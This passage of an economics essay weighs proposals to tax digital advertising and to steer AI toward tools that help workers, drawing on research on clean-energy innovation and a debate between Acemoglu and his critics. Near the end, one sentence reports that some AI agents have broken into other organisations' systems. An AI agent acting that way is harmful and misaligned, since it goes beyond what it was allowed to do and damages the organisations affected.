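Acemoglu has since helped model the harm formally. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that offers entertainment and can charge for subscriptions, show ads or do both. The ads give users real information about whether a product suits them, but they also make some unsuitable products look good. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, and naive users underestimate it.

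Suppose, for illustration, that a product suits half of all users, and its ad looks promising to 90% of those it suits and 60% of those it doesn't. A sophisticated user who sees a promising ad puts the chance that the product suits them at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. A naive user who thinks the ad looks promising to only 10% of those it doesn't suit puts the chance at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, and buys too much. The seller responds to the extra demand by raising the price, so sophisticated users lose too.

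Competition doesn't remove the problem. Two companies with identical products would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit, but ads give different users different impressions of the products, which lets both companies charge more. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if a platform would otherwise use ads, a high enough flat tax on its advertising revenue makes users better off by pushing it towards subscriptions. They did not calibrate the model, so it doesn't specifically support a rate of 50%.

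Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, found little sign of harm in an experiment that had kept ads out of some Facebook users' feeds for years. They measured how much 53,083 people valued access to Facebook, and found no significant difference between those who saw ads and those who didn't. Either people mind the ads very little, or the ads' benefits offset the annoyance. Acemoglu and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, reply that the main harms may come through the wider market. For example, if ads raise the price of a product, people with ad-free feeds pay the higher price too, so comparing the two groups would miss the effect.

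The economist Joshua Gans raised a different problem on the blog Digitopoly in 2019, soon after Romer's first article. Subscribers may read more carefully, but the tax would also affect people who don't pay for content. Gans expects most of them would turn to something else rather than subscribe and become better informed. He also finds targeted ads more useful than untargeted ones. And he suspects companies could avoid the tax by placing an ad for baseball fans on a sports page instead of tracking who likes baseball.

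Romer's 2021 version closes part of that gap, because it covers all digital ads shown in the United States, though not ads in a printed newspaper. He cites subscriptions to Netflix, Duolingo and Substack as evidence that people will pay for digital services they value. Their success shows that many people will pay, but not that people with little money could afford to replace everything they now get free. Gans concluded that the proposal needed more research before action. Romer answered on the podcast that policy, like the technology industry, needs some trial and error.

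The model of Acemoglu and colleagues is of little use for studying poorer users, because in its basic form everyone values the entertainment equally and a subscription prices nobody out. Ji and colleagues model a chatbot company whose customers differ in how much they value good answers. They find that ads can pay for useful service for people who would otherwise get none. Other users are worse off, including some who never see an ad, because the company lowers the quality of its middle plans, which leaves premium customers with a worse alternative and lets it charge them more. In some cases a moderate limit on advertising serves users better than a ban or no limit.

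OpenAI makes a similar case for its own ads, which it says help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that a company could avoid the tax and still offer some free content by dropping ads and charging for the rest, as Substack does. This works well for articles, which cost almost nothing to show to one more reader. A chatbot uses computing power for every answer, so its free version would probably have to be more limited.

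### Who would pay the tax?

A platform might respond to the tax by raising its advertising prices. Brookings gives the example of a local restaurant that pays more for search ads while the platform keeps its business model. The Progressive Policy Institute, a critic of Maryland's tax, says that before the internet, local businesses had few alternatives to expensive newspaper and television ads. When opponents in Maryland argued that a tax would hurt such businesses, Romer called the argument a smokescreen, according to the Baltimore radio station WYPR.

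The limited evidence so far supports the critics. *Romer's Progressive Tax on Digital Advertising*, a wiki article, reports that companies have largely passed on digital services taxes, which several countries charge on revenue from online platforms. But those taxes are small. To keep the same income per ad, a platform has to raise its price by about 3% after a 3% tax but double it after a 50% tax, and many advertisers would presumably respond to a doubled price by buying fewer ads or leaving. That would serve Acemoglu and Johnson's purpose, but with some harm to small businesses.

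Romer's design may do more to limit these price rises. Smaller platforms would pay no tax on their first $5 billion, so advertisers could turn to them if Google raised its prices. Under Acemoglu and Johnson's tax, far more of the alternatives would face the same 50% rate.

A tax on revenue can also exceed a company's profit. Brookings repeats an example from the Tax Foundation, a research group, in which a company makes $15 of profit on $100 of revenue. A 3% tax takes $3, or 20% of the profit. A 50% tax would take $50, so the company would have to change its prices or its business model. Romer rejected the charge that such tax bills would destroy Google and Facebook, replying that $22 billion each would only have returned them to roughly their 2018 receipts.

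### Maryland and the digital services taxes

Maryland was the first US state to enact a tax on digital advertising. Romer testified for the bill in January 2020, as JD Supra reported. The governor vetoed the bill, but the legislature overrode the veto in February 2021. The tax took effect in 2022 for companies with at least $1 million of digital advertising revenue in Maryland and more than $100 million of revenue worldwide.

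The rate is 2.5%, rising to 5% for companies with global revenue of $1 billion, 7.5% at $5 billion and 10% at $15 billion. Unlike Romer's rates, each of these applies to all of a company's taxable revenue, according to the National Taxpayers Union, which opposes the tax. A company with $100 million of advertising revenue in Maryland would owe $2.5 million more once its global revenue reached $15 billion.

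Maryland's digital advertising tax raised about $93 million in 2022 and $82.5 million in 2023. Maryland's experience is weak evidence about whether a national tax would change business models. The state has less than 2% of the US population, so even the top rate costs a platform only around 0.2% of its national advertising revenue.

More than a dozen companies have sued over Maryland's tax. In August 2025, a federal appeals court struck down a provision that barred companies from adding a fee or surcharge to pass the tax on to customers. The court held that the provision violated the First Amendment by restricting what companies could tell customers about the tax, but it left the rest of the law in place. Opponents also argue that the tax violates the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which bars discriminatory taxes on internet commerce, because Maryland does not tax print or radio ads in the same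 way. The state replies that digital ads are a different service because they target individuals and measure their responses.

In *State Digital Services Taxes*, Kim and Shanske offer another defence, arguing that people exchange their attention and data for "free" services and that ordinary taxes miss this barter. ITEP, a US tax-policy institute that supports taxing advertising, reports in *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age* that Utah and Washington have recently joined Maryland, Hawaii and New Mexico in taxing some or all advertising sales.

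The US government has been the main obstacle to such taxes abroad. Several European countries have digital services taxes, including Austria's 5% tax on online advertising. Canada planned a 3% tax on revenue from digital advertising, online marketplaces, social media and user data, but withdrew it in 2025 after President Trump said he would end trade talks over it. That year the House of Representatives also passed a provision for higher taxes on companies and investors from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair, but Congress dropped it from the final law. Acemoglu and Johnson had expected other countries to be especially willing to adopt their tax because it would fall mostly on US companies. Canada's experience suggests that this also makes the tax risky, at least until the United States has one itself.

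Luigi Zingales, who co-hosted the podcast episode with Romer, likes the advertising tax and compares it to a carbon tax. But he calls such taxes a political "nonstarter", because a few companies lose a lot and fight hard, while everyone else gains only a little. Romer also expects Google and Facebook to fight the tax. In his 2021 essay he asks whether either platform would accept paid political ads in favour of it, and how anyone could check that the platform had delivered them fairly.

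## Does the comparison with clean energy hold? The objections and the evidence

### Did policy redirect energy innovation?

Some of the best evidence that prices redirect research comes from cars. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependence, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) compared "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, with "dirty" patents, for combustion engines, across 80 countries. Firms sell in different countries, so a higher fuel tax in one country affects some firms more than others. When fuel prices in a firm's markets were 10% higher, it produced about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms with a history of dirty patents also tended to keep producing them, as the theory of path dependence predicts.

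Economists compare carbon taxes with research subsidies in models fitted to data, because nobody can observe the same world under each policy alone. The models' rankings conflict. In Acemoglu, Akcigit, Hanley and Kerr's 2016 model of US energy firms, research subsidies ranked well above a carbon tax. Dirty technology's lead is hard to overcome in that model, so a government without a subsidy needs a high carbon tax to start the transition.

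Lemoine (2024), in *Innovation-Led Transitions in Energy Supply*, reached the opposite ranking by relaxing one assumption of the 2012 model. The price and productivity effects cancel in that model because the elasticity of substitution between machines and the resources they use, such as steam engines and coal, is 1. Outside estimates are around 0.4. When the elasticity is below 1, machines get cheaper quickly as they improve, so inventors earn less from improving the dominant technology, and some eventually turn to its rivals. In Lemoine's simulation, the market moves slowly from coal to gas and then to renewables without any policy. The best carbon tax moves most research to renewables at once and is worth twice as much as the best research subsidy.

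Lemoine's working paper, first released in 2017 and revised in 2020, had instead ranked the subsidy above the tax. The best carbon tax used alone provided only 40–60% of the benefits of the best subsidy, because it started low and hardly affected research at first. Lemoine warned that the ranking depended on this. With a lower discount rate or larger climate damages, the best tax started high and did at least as well as the subsidy. The published result fits that warning, since the tax in the published version redirects research immediately. A government that will only accept a low tax at first may therefore still get more from a research subsidy.

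Subsidies for producing clean energy, as opposed to researching it, look weaker. They make energy as a whole cheaper, so buyers switch from dirty to clean energy but also use more energy. Casey, Jeon and Traeger (2023), in *The Macroeconomics of Clean Energy Subsidies*, show that dirty energy use rises if the elasticity of substitution between the two is smaller than the price elasticity of demand for energy. They simulated a 20% subsidy, roughly the size of those in the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022:

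| Policy | Elasticity of substitution | US emissions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% clean subsidy | about 1 | +1.6% | −0.16% |
| 20% clean subsidy | about 2 | −6.6% | almost unchanged |
| Best constant clean subsidy | about 2 | −3.4% | +0.05% |
| Best constant tax on dirty energy | about 2 | −40% | +0.7% |

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite estimates of 2 to 3, which support the lower rows, where the subsidy reduces emissions but by far less than the tax.

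This is a problem for the AI proposals, which rely on grants and public purchasing and include nothing close to a carbon tax. Subsidising AI assistants could also encourage automation, much as cheap clean energy can increase the use of dirty energy. For example, a hospital that builds the data systems for an AI assistant for nurses then has much of what it needs to automate some of their work.

Public purchasing resembles a rule that utilities must buy a minimum share of renewable power. In Lemoine's 2020 simulations, such a rule started an energy transition only if the required share was about 20% or more. Some smaller requirements cost more than they were worth. If AI has a similar threshold, a few pilot purchases by schools and hospitals would do little to change what developers build.

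### Does AI have the same structure?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever power station emits it, but an AI model's effect on workers depends on where it is used. The economic historian Brad DeLong, commenting on Noah Smith's *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), asks how much more of a product people will buy as its cost falls. Suppose a tool halves the labour needed for each unit of output, and the price halves too. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, sales rise by 41% and employment falls by 29%. If the elasticity is 2, sales quadruple and employment doubles. A tax on the tool might be justified in the first industry but would be a mistake in the second.

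Gans makes a related objection in *WTF is pro-Worker AI*. Economists identified fossil fuels as a problem because nobody paid for the pollution, and he thinks a case for steering AI has to start by identifying what the market fails to price. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest candidates, including the harm that job losses do to communities. But they have no estimate of how much of this harm a given AI product causes, so a government could not set a tax equal to it. The government could still remove a tax advantage for automation, which doesn't require an estimate.

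The 2012 model provides another test of the comparison, although applying it to AI is an inference and the relevant elasticities are unknown. In the model, a temporary policy works best when the two technologies are strong substitutes. AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them are often substitutes within one workplace. A school might buy software that takes over a teacher's grading or software that helps the teacher plan lessons, and money spent on one is not available for the other. Across the economy, the two look more like complements, since new work has often followed automation. If so, a temporary subsidy would have no lasting effect on the direction of research.

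Shared base models also weaken the analogy. Developers can use the same language model to build tools that assist workers and tools that replace them, so an advance in that model helps both. The effect of a temporary push is then more likely to fade, as in the variant of the 2012 model where clean and dirty technologies share knowledge, although business models could still keep firms focused on automation.

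Some pro-worker tools might be more like the chimney filter, which needs a permanent subsidy. If employers preferred full automation and bought a tool that assists workers only because the government paid part of the price, they would switch to automation when the payments stopped.

There is better evidence that wages influence automation research. In *Induced Automation*, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues identified automation patents in machinery and measured the wages that the inventing firms' customers paid in 41 countries. When wages for low-skilled workers rose by 1%, the firms produced 2% to 5% more automation patents, with no such increase in other machinery patents. After Germany's Hartz labour market reforms, foreign firms that did more business in Germany reduced their automation innovation.

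These results support Acemoglu's proposal to equalise taxes. If they carried over to AI, making low-skilled labour 5% cheaper to employ would reduce automation research by about 10% to 23%. But they also point to a force that works against lock-in, because automation that pushes wages down makes further automation less profitable. Acemoglu and Restrepo included this self-correcting force in their 2018 model of automation and new tasks. The 2012 model has no comparably strong force limiting dirty energy when the inputs are substitutes.

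Even without lock-in, a government would need to know what it was aiming for. The writer Evgeny Morozov argues that renewable energy had a known goal, while people can discover what AI is for only by experimenting with it. The economist Aaron Benanav replies in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that railways, electricity and the internet also began without clear uses, and that large projects compete for money whether or not their purpose is known. In his example, a school system has 100 million to invest. Teachers can try existing AI tools freely, but a custom system costing 20 or 30 million would displace other projects, so somebody has to decide whether it deserves the money.

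Neither man was writing about Acemoglu's plan. Benanav shows that public bodies cannot avoid choosing among AI projects, which is a good answer to the view that they should leave the direction open. But a programme for pro-worker AI has no measure of progress as simple as a solar programme's cost per kilowatt-hour.

### Can anyone tell in advance which AI will help workers?

Gans doubts that even the definition of pro-worker AI is usable. He argues that expertise earns a premium because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an expert's abilities also reduces what the expertise is worth. Education has the same effect. Literate people lost an advantage when everyone else learned to read, yet nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers.

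The three economists would presumably answer that they already classify such tools as ambiguous. That is consistent, but it leaves officials without a rule for many of the most useful products. One example is the AI teaching assistant that the economists are helping to develop. Gans hopes it will make teachers more effective but points out that it might also let less qualified people teach, which would put it in the ambiguous class. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) endorsed his critique and added that a technology's effect on jobs depends on millions of business decisions.

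Noah Smith, who writes an economics newsletter, goes further and calls steering basically impossible. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, so he could not have known whether the steam engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. Smith's modern example is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but hiring and pay for radiologists then rose. If inventors are this bad at predicting the effects of their own work, Smith argues, a panel of experts would hand out rewards and penalties more or less at random.

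Acemoglu and Johnson also use radiology as an example, to show that people and AI can work better together. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans quotes their account of eye disease in diabetic patients, in which algorithms improve diagnosis most when they pick out the difficult cases and pass them to specialists. The example helps both sides because it shows that complementary uses exist and that a confident expert did not foresee one.

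Smith was explaining why he had not signed a July 2026 statement by economists calling for action to steer AI so that it complements people. Acemoglu signed after helping to revise it. Explaining his decision, Acemoglu described the industry's focus on AGI as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". If he is right, AI companies are already steering the technology, and the choice is between their direction and a more public one.

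Gans accepts part of this. In Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, which collects a public exchange from that autumn, he agrees that people in AI labs build their own preferences into their models and so impose them on everyone else, but his remedy is more experimentation. He worries that restricting where people may use AI would leave discovery to a few, and he would rather deal with problems as they appear. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes the theory behind this view, which he set out in an earlier paper. If people can learn about harms such as job replacement only through real use, faster adoption reveals those harms sooner, and delay postpones both learning about them and the benefits of AI.

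That argument is strongest when society can reverse a bad outcome. If research is path dependent, waiting makes a later correction more expensive, as the ten-year delay did in the 2012 model. Gans and Acemoglu therefore disagree partly about how hard it will be to change AI's direction later, which nobody has measured.

Some of Acemoglu's policies need less foresight than Smith assumes. Equal taxes and stronger competition do not require officials to choose any product, and a prize can depend on what happens to workers after employers adopt a tool. In a July 2026 essay, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu also proposes subsidised demonstration projects and a market for high-quality data from experts. A demonstration can compare workers with and without a tool before the government pays for wider use. It would still miss some effects, such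 as lower pay for experts elsewhere whose skills become less scarce. David Autor, Acemoglu's co-author, is more cautious and spoke of "steering it modestly" at a Hamilton Project event.

The Economist attacked Acemoglu's reputation in August 2026, calling him "oddly unconvincing". Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) reports that the magazine found his views on AI pessimistic and his proposals unspecific. Much of the attack came from unnamed economists. Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) reports that Noah Smith was the only critic named. One anonymous economist accused Acemoglu of building models to promote failed populist policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*. Acemoglu replied that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years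 of work, its criticism was the unconvincing part (Yıldız, 2026, *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*). Anonymous opinions of his reputation are not evidence about AI, so the complaint that his proposals are unspecific matters more, though the nine policies of 2026 partly answer it.

Critics on the left share that complaint. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, defended Acemoglu against The Economist but described his proposals as "all too vague". Its contributor Alberto Garzón notes that Acemoglu wants to revive the organised opposition that workers built in the 19th century. That does not explain how workers would gain power over investment decisions that companies now control.

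Benanav offers a much more specific answer, though for a different economic system. Under his plan, elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider public would sit with technical experts on boards that allocate investment funds, and profit would no longer decide which projects grow. Acemoglu would leave investment with private companies and try to change their incentives. He insists that democratic institutions should decide the direction of a technology this important, and he rejects the argument that it is too complex for ordinary citizens. This answers Smith's question about who should steer, at least in principle, but it doesn't explain how voters would know which tools will help them.

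### Does the pace of AI leave room to steer?

Acemoglu expects the economic effects of AI to arrive slowly. In June 2026 he still forecast that over ten years AI would profitably automate about 5% of tasks and raise total factor productivity by 0.55% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). That gain is roughly one year's growth at the recent slow rate.

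The method, which Acemoglu set out in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024, multiplies the share of tasks affected by the average cost saving. A gain of 0.55% from 5% of tasks implies an average saving of about 11% per task. If AI instead took over 20% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the same method would give a gain of 6%. Those larger numbers are only illustrative, but the estimate depends heavily on the two inputs, and both rise as AI improves.

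His July essay gives reasons to expect slow progress. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program, reached 95% accuracy in 1997, but company takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems kept consumers from benefiting much for two decades. He argues that similar obstacles stand between an impressive AI model and a product that can do a whole job reliably.

In 2023, Gans rejected the assumption of small gains, citing reports that coding assistants raised programmers' productivity by as much as 50%. He also argued that firms have to reorganise to use AI well, so they adopt it mainly where the gains are large. Smith objects that the productivity forecast leaves out parts of Acemoglu's own model.

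Some of the evidence for slow progress is now out of date. The July essay describes AI's successes in coding and radiology as confined to controlled settings, and Benanav wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks on their own, "remain undelivered". As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some have also broken into other organisations' systems, incidents that Gans and Acemoglu discuss in their exchange.

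Employment has changed much less. Smith reports that in mid-2026 the US employment rates of people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT, and that the rate for young graduates had barely moved. One recent study he cites found that companies adopting AI hired more than others in their industry, although growing companies may be more likely to adopt it. Smith takes this stability as a reason not to intervene. But Acemoglu's forecast also implies little change by now, so the employment figures do not settle their dispute. They are also weak evidence about wages and labour's share of income, which matter more to Acemoglu's argument.

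Faster progress in automation would make delay more expensive. In the worked example from the 2012 model, technology improves by 10% every five years, and waiting ten years raises the opening subsidy from 160% of profits to 235%. If technology improved by 10% every year instead, the same wait would reduce the weaker technology from 50% to 19% of the leader's quality and raise the opening subsidy to about 830% of profits. Applying these numbers to AI is speculative, but faster progress would clearly leave governments less time to pass laws and test tools before automation's lead became very expensive to overcome.

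Better AI could also leave fewer jobs in which people add much. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 cases, and an expert who checks them all catches half of the mistakes. The expert prevents five mistakes. If the system improves until it makes only one mistake per 100 cases, the expert does the same amount of checking but prevents only half a mistake on average, so the employer has much less reason to keep paying the expert.

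Acemoglu doubts that this will happen soon in most work. He argues that people learn from a few examples and from each other, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data, so each should do what the other cannot. He told Lichtenberg that very large productivity gains would require something close to AGI, which he does not think is near. If he is wrong, useful pro-worker tools will become harder to invent. In the example, halving researchers' chance of success with these tools would raise the opening subsidy from 160% to 420% of profits. Machines might also soon take over some of the new tasks the tools created.
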